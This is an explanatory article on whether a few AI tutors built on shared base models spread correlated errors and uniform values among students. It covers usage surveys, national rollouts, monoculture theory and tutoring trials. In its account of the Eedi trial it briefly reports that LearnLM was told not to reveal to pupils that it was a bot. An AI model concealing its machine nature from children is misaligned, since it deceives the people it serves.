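# Shared errors and shared values when a few AI tutors teach most students

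## What AI tutors are and how few models stand behind them

An AI tutor is a language-model system that students use to learn. These include general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the study modes inside such chatbots, and dedicated tutoring products that schools or parents buy. Students ask them for explanations, worked solutions, exercises and comments on their writing. Human tutors do the same work, but they learned their subjects from different teachers and books, so they have different blind spots. One AI model can answer millions of students on the same day. Those students may all pick up the same mistakes, see disputed questions presented the same way and get similar exercises. They may also get a better explanation than anyone nearby could give.

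### From language model to tutor

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and, for any sequence of tokens, computes a probability for each token that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

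$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside the program. Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well, then train it further on tasks, sample conversations and ratings so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. After release, every user of that version gets the same weights. Two students who ask the same question may still see different wording, because the model picks words partly by chance and the students' earlier messages differ.

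Turning such a model into a tutor can take little work. The company writes instructions that the model receives before the student's first message, such as "the pupil is twelve," "use metric units" or "do not write the essay." The product may also search a textbook or a teacher's notes and add relevant passages to the conversation, so that the answer follows the course's definitions. A study mode is largely a further set of instructions telling the model to give hints and ask questions before it gives a solution. Estonia has a national version of this. Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, describes how researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI so that the company's Estonian-language service for schools would respond to pupils with questions. Dedicated products go further. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford University's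 National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), distinguishes general tools, which often just supply answers, from student-focused ones with learning goals, step-by-step guidance and a link to the curriculum.

Adding course material and instructions to a tutor does not change the underlying model. The material can correct the model on the points it covers, and the instructions can make the model hold back an answer. But when a pupil asks about something outside the syllabus, the explanation comes from the same weights the ordinary chatbot uses. Some companies also train the model further on teaching conversations, though they start from weights that other products share.

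Computer tutors are much older than chatbots. Intelligent tutoring systems, which researchers began to build in the 1970s, follow hand-written rules and keep an explicit model of what each student can do. In an algebra tutor, one rule might be to subtract b from both sides of an equation of the form ax + b = c. Developers also write rules for expected mistakes, such as adding b instead of subtracting it, each with a hint attached. The program compares every step the student takes with these rules. Carnegie Mellon University's Cognitive Tutor for mathematics is a well-known example.

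The student model in such systems is often a running probability that the pupil has mastered a skill. Write L for that probability, s for the chance that a pupil who has the skill slips, and g for the chance that a pupil without it guesses right. After a correct answer, the system updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{mastered}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{L(1-s)}{L(1-s)+(1-L)g}$$

With L = 0.4, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75, and one wrong answer lowers it to about 0.08. The full method then adds a small allowance for learning during the exercise. The system keeps setting problems on that skill until the estimate passes a threshold, commonly 0.95.

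A faulty rule in a rule-based tutor can therefore mislead everyone who uses it, but an author can find the rule and rewrite it. Such a tutor covers a narrow range of topics, because someone has to write the rules for each one. A language model will discuss almost any school topic, but no one wrote its explanations in advance, and no single line of code contains a given mistake. It also doesn't keep an estimate of the pupil's skills from week to week unless the product around it adds one.

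### Product, base model and provider

Use of AI tutors can concentrate at three layers: the product the student opens, the base model (the language model underneath it), and the provider, which is the company that trains the base model and decides how it should behave. In March 2023, for example, Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, the premium tier of the language app Duolingo, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot (later renamed Copilot) all ran on GPT-4, a base model from OpenAI. A school that gave its pupils all three products would have relied on one base model and one provider.

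A factual error about chemistry most likely comes from the base model, and every product built on that model shares it. The practice of ending each reply with a quiz question may come from one product's instructions. A rule about how to treat abortion or a contested border usually comes from the provider and can apply to several base models at once. Surveys almost always count products, which students can name, but this can overstate or understate the number of models in use. Two brands may share a model, while one brand may route free and paying users to different models and replace both within months.

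Correlated errors are mistakes that tutors make together more often than they would if they erred independently. Suppose two pupils ask different AI tutors why a wing produces lift, and both tutors reply that the air above has farther to travel and must speed up to rejoin the air below. The explanation is false, since the two streams do not rejoin, but textbooks repeated it for decades, so similar training text can lead different models to repeat it. The pupils compare notes and take the agreement as confirmation. If two tutors each err on 10% of questions, independent errors would overlap on 1% of questions, so an overlap of 6% would mean that their errors are correlated.

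In a monoculture, most students are taught by the same model, or by models that behave alike. In a class of thirty, for example, ten pupils might use a chatbot, ten a homework app and ten the school's licensed tutor, all built on one base model. If that model teaches division by a fraction as "flip and multiply" without explaining why it works, all thirty pupils miss the explanation, though the teacher sees three different brands. In a polyculture, the opposite case, pupils would learn from many sources whose errors and choices are independent of one another.

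Value monoculture means that most students meet the same framing, emphasis or verdict on questions where informed people disagree. Suppose a history class writes on whether the United States was justified in dropping the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Every student asks an AI tutor for help, and every tutor puts the expected casualties of an invasion first and Japan's peace feelers last. Each sentence the tutors write may be accurate, but the essays all start from the same weighing of the arguments.

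### How many students use which chatbot

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*). In an Austrian survey of 500 people aged 11 to 17 at about the same time, 94% used chatbots, according to Saferinternet.at's *AI chatbots as everyday companions for young people* (2026). Kaiser-Müller's *Neue Studie* (2026) adds figures for individual products. The German digital industry association Bitkom published figures for comparison in 2026, covering AI users in general rather than students specifically.

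| Source | Who answered | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti | US teenagers, 13–17 | 59% | 23% | 14% | 20% |
| Kaiser-Müller | Austrians, 11–17 | 90% | 23% | 11% | – |
| Bitkom | German AI users | 71% | 50% | 43% | 35% |

Most of the gap between 59% and 90% reflects how many young people use chatbots at all, rather than how concentrated that use is. Among those who use chatbots, about 92% use ChatGPT in the American survey (59% out of 64%) and about 96% in the Austrian one. Recruitment may explain part of the rest, since Pew drew its sample from a panel built by randomly sampling home addresses, while the Austrian survey was smaller and online.

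The American figures also show that teenagers who use any of the six chatbots Pew asked about use two on average. The shares for the six, including Character.ai at 9% and Claude at 3%, add up to 128%. A second chatbot gives some protection against a monoculture if it has a different base model. Copilot may add little for a teenager who already uses ChatGPT, because Microsoft built it on OpenAI's models and added others only later.

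Newer surveys show use still rising. In Germany's annual JIM media survey, 92% of the 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 questioned in 2026 had used AI (EconoTimes, *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications*, 2026). Three quarters of those users, or about 69% of the age group, had used it for homework or learning. By summer 2025, 84% of German teenagers had used ChatGPT, up from 57% a year earlier. In Switzerland, two thirds of 12- to 19-year-olds use generative AI for research, up from less than a quarter two years before (Hagen, *Studie*, 2026).

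Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (27 October 2026) summarizes a census of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 in the United States by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, with ChatGPT again the most popular chatbot. Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used AI, although the main chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. These figures cover free-time use, so they are not a direct continuation of Pew's series.

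Product counts also miss the models inside search engines, which students can depend on without opening a chatbot. *JIM-Studie 2026 veröffentlicht* (bildungsklick, 2026) reports that one in four young Germans reads only the AI-written answer when using a search engine.

### Rollouts by companies and governments

Until recently most pupils found these tools on their own, but companies now introduce them through schools. In August 2026 Google made Gemini available to American school pupils of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes schools deciding only afterwards whether to permit it. Google had already made large inroads district by district. Miami-Dade County in Florida, the country's third-largest school system, introduced Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students, according to Singer. The American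 and Austrian figures for Gemini predate the August change, so they probably understate its current use in schools.

The most ambitious national agreement is El Salvador's. On 11 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2025) announced that within two years it would deploy its chatbot Grok in more than 5,000 public schools, for over one million students. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a Salvadoran school reform that includes virtual tutors had reached 1,000 schools and aimed to serve about 500,000 students. But the reform has World Bank backing and began in ten schools in 2024, before the xAI agreement, so its growth is a poor measure of how far Grok has spread. In August 2026, President Nayib Bukele replied to a post by Musk about Grok in Salvadoran education by promising good news, according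 to *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026).

In September, Bukele claimed that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had reached the level of Germany and Sweden on PISA, the international school test (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). He later clarified that the results came from the pilot and were not the national average (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). The pilot also included teacher training, new teaching methods and monitoring of pupils' progress (Graterol, *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para "transformar la educación pública"*). Even if the scores are accurate, they cannot show how much the tutors contributed.

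Other agreements reach fewer pupils than their size suggests. Singer reports that Kazakhstan's deal, announced in November 2025, provides 165,000 educators with ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's service for schools and universities. In the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft promised AI tools and training to a combined total of more than 200,000 students and educators. Iceland's national pilot gives several hundred teachers Gemini or Anthropic's Claude but excludes pupils for now. Teachers who plan lessons with a model can still pass its choices on to a class, but they have the chance to check them first.

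Agreements of this kind can create concentration within a country even when the global market is divided. If five providers split the world's schools evenly, a country that signed with one of them would still have a monoculture.

### Having used a chatbot and being taught by one

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, published in February 2026 and based on a survey from the previous autumn, found that 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with that help, 21% did some of it and 23% a little, while 45% had not used chatbots for schoolwork. The one in ten amount to roughly two million teenagers, which is a large group but far from most students.

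More than 80% of the young Germans questioned regard chatbots as a search engine, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Als Lernhilfe oder Freundin* (2026), and a reference source plays a smaller part in learning than a teacher who plans the course. Students who have access to an AI tutor also may not use it. NSSA cites trials in two American school districts in which 40% to 47% of students never opened the AI tutor when left to work independently, and those who did log on averaged two to five minutes a week.

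The statement that a few AI tutors teach most students is therefore partly a projection. In the countries surveyed above, most teenagers have used a chatbot, and ChatGPT is usually among the ones they use. Regular use for study is less common. EconoTimes reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots for learning at least weekly in the 2025 PISA round. The projection that most students will be taught mainly by AI tutors assumes that use will keep growing as it has in Switzerland and that rollouts will reach pupils as well as teachers. Neither is certain, and New York City has barred most student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade for the current school year.

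## The case against letting a few tutors teach everyone

The familiar warning about monoculture comes from farming. A region that plants a single variety of wheat does well until a fungus arrives that the variety can't resist. By that analogy, a shared AI tutor is dangerous only after a shock, such as a botched update. Critics of concentration also have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on a shock. Its clearest version is about companies hiring staff, and only some of its steps apply to a classroom.

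### How a better adviser can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see what a candidate is worth, so each ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, whereas the evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

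Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the humans and 2.2 for the algorithm, a human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. A firm's average payoff is as follows.

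| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 it would have averaged if neither had. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm's extra accuracy (1.478 instead of 1.429). But the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's runner-up, worth 1.000 on average. With two human evaluators, it would have had a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, and its hire would have been worth 1.054.

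Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is that a firm hiring second does better with a fresh ranking than with its rival's ranking, if both are equally accurate. The other is that it does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain. Write U with one letter for the average value of the first hire, and U with two letters for the second hire, where the letters give the methods of the first and second firm (A for algorithm, H for human). At equal accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers a human. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere in between it is indifferent, and at that point the total value W of the two hires satisfies

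$$W_{AA}=U_A+U_{AA}=U_H+U_{AH}<U_H+U_{HH}=W_{HH}$$

The middle equality expresses the indifference, and the inequality expresses the condition about weaker competition. If the algorithm were slightly better, each firm would strictly prefer it, even though both would gain if neither used it. The same pattern appears in Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and the paper's own examples are mild. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. In another example the loss is about 4%. A much more accurate algorithm helps everyone, and under some ranking models sharing causes no loss. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a more general version of the model (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper). They show that firms that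 choose selfishly get at least half of the best achievable total, provided the advice puts any two candidates in the right order more often than not. They describe this result as reassuring. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes systematically biased, and it can vanish. Critics of shared tutors worry about systematically biased advice, such as the false account of lift.

### Shared parts and shared failures

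Few schools will use literally the same product, so the argument also needs a link between similar products and similar failures. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this link the component-sharing hypothesis: if systems share training data or an underlying model, they will tend to fail the same people. They count a systemic failure when every system fails the same person, and compare the observed rate with the rate to expect from independent systems:

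$$H=\frac{P(\text{all systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails})\times\dots\times P(\text{system }k\text{ fails})}$$

A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The same ratio can be calculated over questions instead of people. If two tutors each err on 10% of questions and both err on the same 6%, H is 6.

The hypothesis held up fairly well for training data. The researchers trained several classifiers on German credit records and American census data, using either the same examples for each classifier or separate examples from the same source. Sharing the examples generally raised H, but error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

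The results for shared base models were mixed. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers that started from a shared image model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of the prediction. On text, failures overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small layer on top, and less when they retrained the whole model. Most AI tutors resemble the first case, since they leave the base model's weights unchanged. But these were small classifiers from 2022 working on narrow tasks, so they only suggest what to expect from tutors. Later papers can overstate the finding. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), for example, cites the study as support for the hypothesis for shared foundation models too, without mentioning the mixed results.

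### Failing the same student every time

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask why such overlap should matter morally. They argue that a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being silly but wrongs no one, because an employer owes applicants no duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Racial discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons.) An arbitrary rule can become wrong when it is applied widely. For example, a hiring algorithm might reject Williams College graduates because the few in its data happened to be bad employees. If most employers use that algorithm, Williams graduates are shut out of most jobs. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong is this exclusion from a whole area of life, and that it is worse the more complete the exclusion and the more important the area.

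Creel and Hellman also doubt that competition between vendors is enough to prevent it. Rival companies often train on the same few datasets because good data is expensive. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled pictures, rely too heavily on background textures and can confidently mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision, so that no applicant meets the same mistake everywhere.

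In teaching, the counterpart is a student whom the tutor cannot help. A boy might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, so that 52 − 38 becomes 26, while his tutor keeps treating this as carelessness and telling him to check his work. If his tutor is human, a new teacher the next year may spot the misconception. If his maths app, homework helper and school chatbot all run on one base model, he may get the same useless advice for years. Checks on group averages could overlook him. In the census experiment by Bommasani and colleagues, failures were concentrated on particular individuals, while the figures for racial groups stayed close to what chance would produce.

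The argument against monoculture is in one respect stronger for schools than for employers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without work but not how many do. Good explanations are not in fixed supply, so when a tutor fails one student, no place opens for another. Monoculture could therefore raise the total number of students who never understand subtraction.

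It is weaker in another respect. A student who uses a chatbot can still ask a teacher or a friend, or read a different textbook, whereas an employer's algorithm can shut an applicant out. The student can also ask the chatbot to try another way. The harm grows only as AI tutors replace those other sources, and so far only about one in ten American teenagers does most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

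### What carries over from hiring to teaching

Schools have the same reason as firms to choose the shared option. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which students corrected their misconceptions as well with LearnLM, a Google model supervised by human tutors, as with human tutors alone. Students taught with LearnLM also did better on the topics that followed. A head teacher has no reason to choose a worse tutor merely because other schools use the better one.

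But the firms lose out because only one of them can hire the best candidate. Students don't compete in this way when they learn, since any number of them can use the same explanation or learn the same fact. Outside tutoring, the hiring model largely applies when an AI system ranks applicants for scarce university places.

Students who share a tutor also lose the chance to correct one another. A girl who learned about lift from a pilot can tell her classmates that the two streams of air do not rejoin. Her classmates get most of the benefit, and her school gets no credit for it when it compares test scores. So each school may choose the tutor that is best for its own students while the schools as a group end up with too little variety. This resembles the firms' problem, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not cover it. The loss could be much larger or smaller than in their examples.

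### Five classmates and a vote

A small calculation shows how much correction is at stake. Five classmates each have a tutor that is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no facts. They believe what it tells them, then settle each fact by majority vote. If the tutors err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same fact:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{5-k}\approx 0.000078$$

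Suppose five students each use a different tutor, and each tutor is wrong on 2% of facts. If the tutors' errors are independent, the majority of the students is wrong on about 0.008% of facts, or one in 13,000. If all five use the same tutor, they are always right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong on 2% of facts, about 250 times as often. If the tutors all repeat one common answer half the time and are otherwise independent, the majority is wrong on about 1% of facts (half of 2%, plus half of 0.008%).

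| Relation between the tutors | Wrong beliefs per student, per 1,000 facts | Facts per 1,000 on which classmates disagree | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 96 | 0.008% |
| Common answer half the time | 20 | 48 | 1% |
| One shared tutor | 20 | 0 | 2% |

The average number of wrong beliefs is the same in all three cases, so testing students individually would show no difference. The cases differ in whether anyone in the group has reason to look something up. Nearly every mistake produces a disagreement when the tutors are independent, but the five classmates who share one tutor agree on everything, including the 20 facts they have wrong.

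Even a little copying between tutors makes the majority wrong much more often. If the tutors repeat a common answer only 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 0.2% of facts, roughly 27 times the figure for independent tutors. This strengthens the case against monoculture, but it also makes the usual remedy of adding a second or third brand harder, because a new brand helps only if its errors are different. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, but no detectable spread of those errors into the forecasts of experienced people.

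The example makes the alternative look better than it is, because human teachers read the same textbooks and attend the same training colleges, so their errors are correlated too. The fair comparison is between AI tutors and the teachers students would otherwise have, and those teachers would not reach 0.008%. Instead of voting on facts, students argue, defer to whoever is confident or forget to compare answers.

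An experiment on real groups supports the basic mechanism. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues put 600 people into groups of four and had them estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw the others' previous estimates and a thermometer, which was accurate, though they had been told it might not be. In some groups, the software distorted each estimate separately for every reader. In others, it distorted each estimate once, so several people could see the same wrong number. Groups with shared distortions spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature. Their members followed one another no more closely, but following did more harm because the distortions coincided. Separate distortions sometimes helped groups correct themselves better than groups that saw undistorted estimates. The distortions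 were small and affected messages between equals, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how a mistaken tutor would affect a class.

### Mill's objection to uniform education

The vote assumes that every question has a right answer that someone could look up, but many school subjects include questions without such an answer. For those questions, the case against shared tutors draws on *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill wanted the state to compel parents to educate their children and to help poor families with the fees, but not to run most of the schools. A general state education, he wrote, is "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another." He thought the mould would be whatever pleased those in power, whether a monarch, priests or a democratic majority, and that the better such schools worked, the more they would control people's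 minds. He would accept state schools only as one experiment among many competing ones, except in a country that had no other way to provide schooling. Defenders of a national AI tutor could fairly cite that exception where teachers are scarce.

Mill's reasons go back to his argument earlier in the book that people are often wrong and improve because experience and discussion correct them. They may trust a belief when others have been free to attack it and have failed. Even a wise and well-meaning authority cannot replace that free discussion. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he admired above almost any other ruler, but who persecuted the Christians, sincerely believing he was protecting society. By the same reasoning, relying on one tutor would be risky even if it were fairer than the average teacher, because it would have some blind spots, and people who learned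 everything from it would be poorly placed to find them.

In the history class whose AI tutors all weigh the bombing of Hiroshima in the same way, students will question that judgment only if someone in the room learned to start from something else, perhaps the laws of war or a grandparent's memories. Societies have depended on such people. In 1688 a few Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, whose religious upbringing set them apart from most colonists, signed a protest against slavery when most of their neighbours took it for granted. Being taught differently doesn't make anyone right, but a society in which everyone learned the same judgment has fewer ways to discover that it was a bad one.

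This does not require everyone to learn from a different source. If one student in ten had a teacher or tutor independent of the dominant one, 96% of randomly formed classes of thirty would include at least one such student. A lone dissenter would be outvoted but could still raise the objection. In practice such students would cluster in certain schools and regions, so many classes would have none. Still, the argument is stronger against near-total concentration than against a popular tutor when a sizable minority of students use alternatives.

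Mill was writing about governments, and a company that offers a chatbot cannot compel anyone to use it. That difference shrinks when a government adopts one company's tutor for its public schools, as El Salvador has agreed to do with Grok. A more serious objection to applying Mill's argument here is that a chatbot, unlike a catechism, can argue any side of a question on request. Mill proposed that examinations on religion and politics should test only whether students know who holds which opinion and on what grounds, and a single tutor could teach that to everyone. But someone would still have to decide which questions count as disputed and which argument students meet first, and under a value monoculture one provider would make those choices for most of a generation.

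## The case for shared tutors

Human teachers' errors are correlated too, so defenders of shared tutors can accept that a monoculture does some harm and still deny that schools had much variety to lose. They also make a positive case based on price, pooled knowledge and how quickly one correction can spread.

### Teachers already make the same mistakes

Hedden and Raghavan object that models that treat human judges as independent make human judgment look better than it is. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent, so when one manager misjudges an applicant, the manager at the next firm often makes the same mistake.

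For much of the twentieth century, schoolbooks printed a map of the tongue with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back. The map came from a misreading of a German paper of 1901. Any pupil can disprove it by putting salt on the tip of the tongue, yet thousands of teachers who had never met taught it. Schools have also long shared teaching materials and curricula. The McGuffey Readers, a series of American schoolbooks that began in 1836, sold about 120 million copies, and England has had a National Curriculum since 1988.

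A majority vote among the five classmates corrects fewer errors when their teachers make the same mistakes. As an illustration, if each classmate has a different teacher, each teacher is wrong on 5% of facts, and the teachers all give one common answer half the time, the majority is wrong on about 2.6% of facts. A single AI tutor that is wrong on 2% does better, and it also leaves each pupil with fewer false beliefs. The shared tutor does better roughly when its error rate is below the rate of errors the teachers share, which is 2.5% here. That rate is hard to measure and surely differs between arithmetic and history.

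Still, a curriculum mostly determines which topics a class covers, and the teacher decides how to explain them. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a trial of Aila, a lesson planner that suggests objectives based on the National Curriculum. The trial involved 464 teachers in 108 English schools. Those who used Aila refined its plans themselves and used it less over the ten weeks. Fewer than one in five felt that it had meaningfully influenced their teaching. Pupils got the shared material only after a teacher had changed it, but an AI tutor explains things to the pupil directly. Critics could also read the tongue map on a printed page, whereas a chatbot gives its explanation in a private conversation, in wording that changes each time.

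### Building one model out of many

The strongest theoretical result against sharing comes from a larger version of the hiring model. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) study a market with many firms and many applicants. Each firm scores each applicant at their true value plus random noise and makes an offer to everyone whose score passes a cutoff. Applicants take the offer they like best. If the firms score independently, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so the outcome depends on their highest score. With enough firms, that highest score separates good applicants from bad ones almost perfectly, and nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants even though each firm judges badly on its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who modeled two firms, had found only a modest loss from sharing.

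Sharing has a benefit for applicants in this model. Anyone who passes the cutoff at one firm passes it everywhere, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The result about independent firms also holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg in which large errors are common, and independent scoring there is no better than picking applicants at random.

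Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that a monoculture can use the same information as a polyculture if someone averages the scores from all the independent algorithms and gives every firm the result. They simulated this with 1,000 candidates whose values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and with noise in the scores that had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same noisy score for each candidate. Under polyculture, each firm saw its own score, and under the combined monoculture, all firms saw the average of those scores. Over 1,000 runs, hires were best under the combined monoculture, slightly worse under polyculture, and worst under ordinary monoculture. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once, and for every number of firms they tried.

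The reason is that averaging cancels noise. If k scores each have noise of standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the noise left in the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging 25 independent scores cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1. Firms that rely on one shared score get about 89% of the advantage over an average hire that perfect knowledge would give them, and firms that rely on the averaged score get about 99.5%. Polyculture does slightly worse than averaging because each firm uses only its own score.

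But the gain depends heavily on ρ. Spiro found a ρ of 0.77 among AI forecasters. At that value, averaging 25 scores raises the 89% only to about 91%, and adding more models of the same kind barely helps.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining opinions is practical in hiring, since someone would have to ask every manager for one, which defeats the purpose of having an algorithm. Combining is easier for tutors, because a product can put a pupil's question to several base models and compare the answers for a fraction of a penny. A single language model is arguably a combination already, since it learned from the writing of millions of people, but it learned what they commonly write. If most of them repeat the false account of lift, the model may too. Averaging also works only for quantities. The mean of three estimates of a boiling point is probably a better estimate, but a blend of three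 accounts of Hiroshima is one more account, and in a monoculture every class would get it.

### LearnLM on the Eedi platform

Trials can test whether a shared tutor teaches as well as a person. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports one that Google ran with Eedi, a British mathematics platform, between 13 May and 30 June 2025. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. On Eedi, pupils work through short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of the pupils saw a prewritten hint about the misconception behind their answer, and the other 74 got an online chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision.

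The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and a human name. Its instructions were to ask guiding questions, not give the answer away and not let pupils know it was a bot. Pupils had consented to a trial in which tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat, so the results provide little evidence of how children treat a tutor they know is a machine.

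LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926, with a median change of 59 characters. The share sent unchanged rises to 76.4% if it includes messages with changes of only one or two characters, usually a deleted emoji. In 44% of the edited messages, the tutor adjusted the pace, typically because LearnLM's draft went deeper when the pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 34% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% adjusted its tone.

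| After the help, the pupil answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one further attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is the least informative, because the pupil had just discussed that question with a tutor. A pupil who only ruled out the earlier answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. The last row comes closest to measuring learning, because the pupil faced a new topic without having had any help on it. LearnLM's lead over human tutors in that row is 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. Pupils who had needed no help in the first place got 69.0% of these questions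 right.

This is good evidence that a supervised model can match qualified teachers at short bursts of maths help when the platform has already diagnosed the problem. It doesn't show that the gains last, because the next unit came on the same day. As the researchers acknowledge, it also provides little evidence about history or literature. Nor did it test a monoculture, since seventeen teachers reviewed what the model wrote before pupils saw it, and changed a quarter of it.

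Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) sets out a plan for a bigger trial that addresses some of this. Each of 1,200 pupils in ten schools gets the same kind of help for a whole term and then sits an outside standardized test. Human tutors still check every AI message. In *Launched*, Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to be out yet.

### Pupils who have no tutor

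For most children, the alternative to an AI tutor is no tutor. The British government plans to offer AI tutoring tools to schools by the end of 2027, and its press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, presents them as a substitute for the private lessons that richer families buy. Only one in four disadvantaged pupils in England gets at least a grade 5 in both English and maths at GCSE (the national exams at 16), compared with over half of their classmates.

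The case for shared tutors rests mainly on price. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people practising questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. AI and expert human tutors produced equivalent gains. One of the AI tutors cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the human tutors.

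People who sit the GRE are adults with a reason to study, and results for school pupils are less favourable. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's study *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published in December 2026, found that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one lessons with a person. The Chinese newspaper 中国科学报 reported in *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026) that the AI may have helped students persevere with hard problems, but did less than teachers to help them master those problems or relieve stress. For a child who would otherwise have no tutor, one half as good as a person would still be worth having.

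Lack of equipment and lack of sustained use are bigger obstacles. Many poorer pupils in Britain have no laptop for homework, according to the Sutton Trust's *Artificial advantage* (2025), so free software can widen the gap between them and richer pupils that it is meant to close. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* reports that most American children who are given AI tutors don't use them long enough to benefit.

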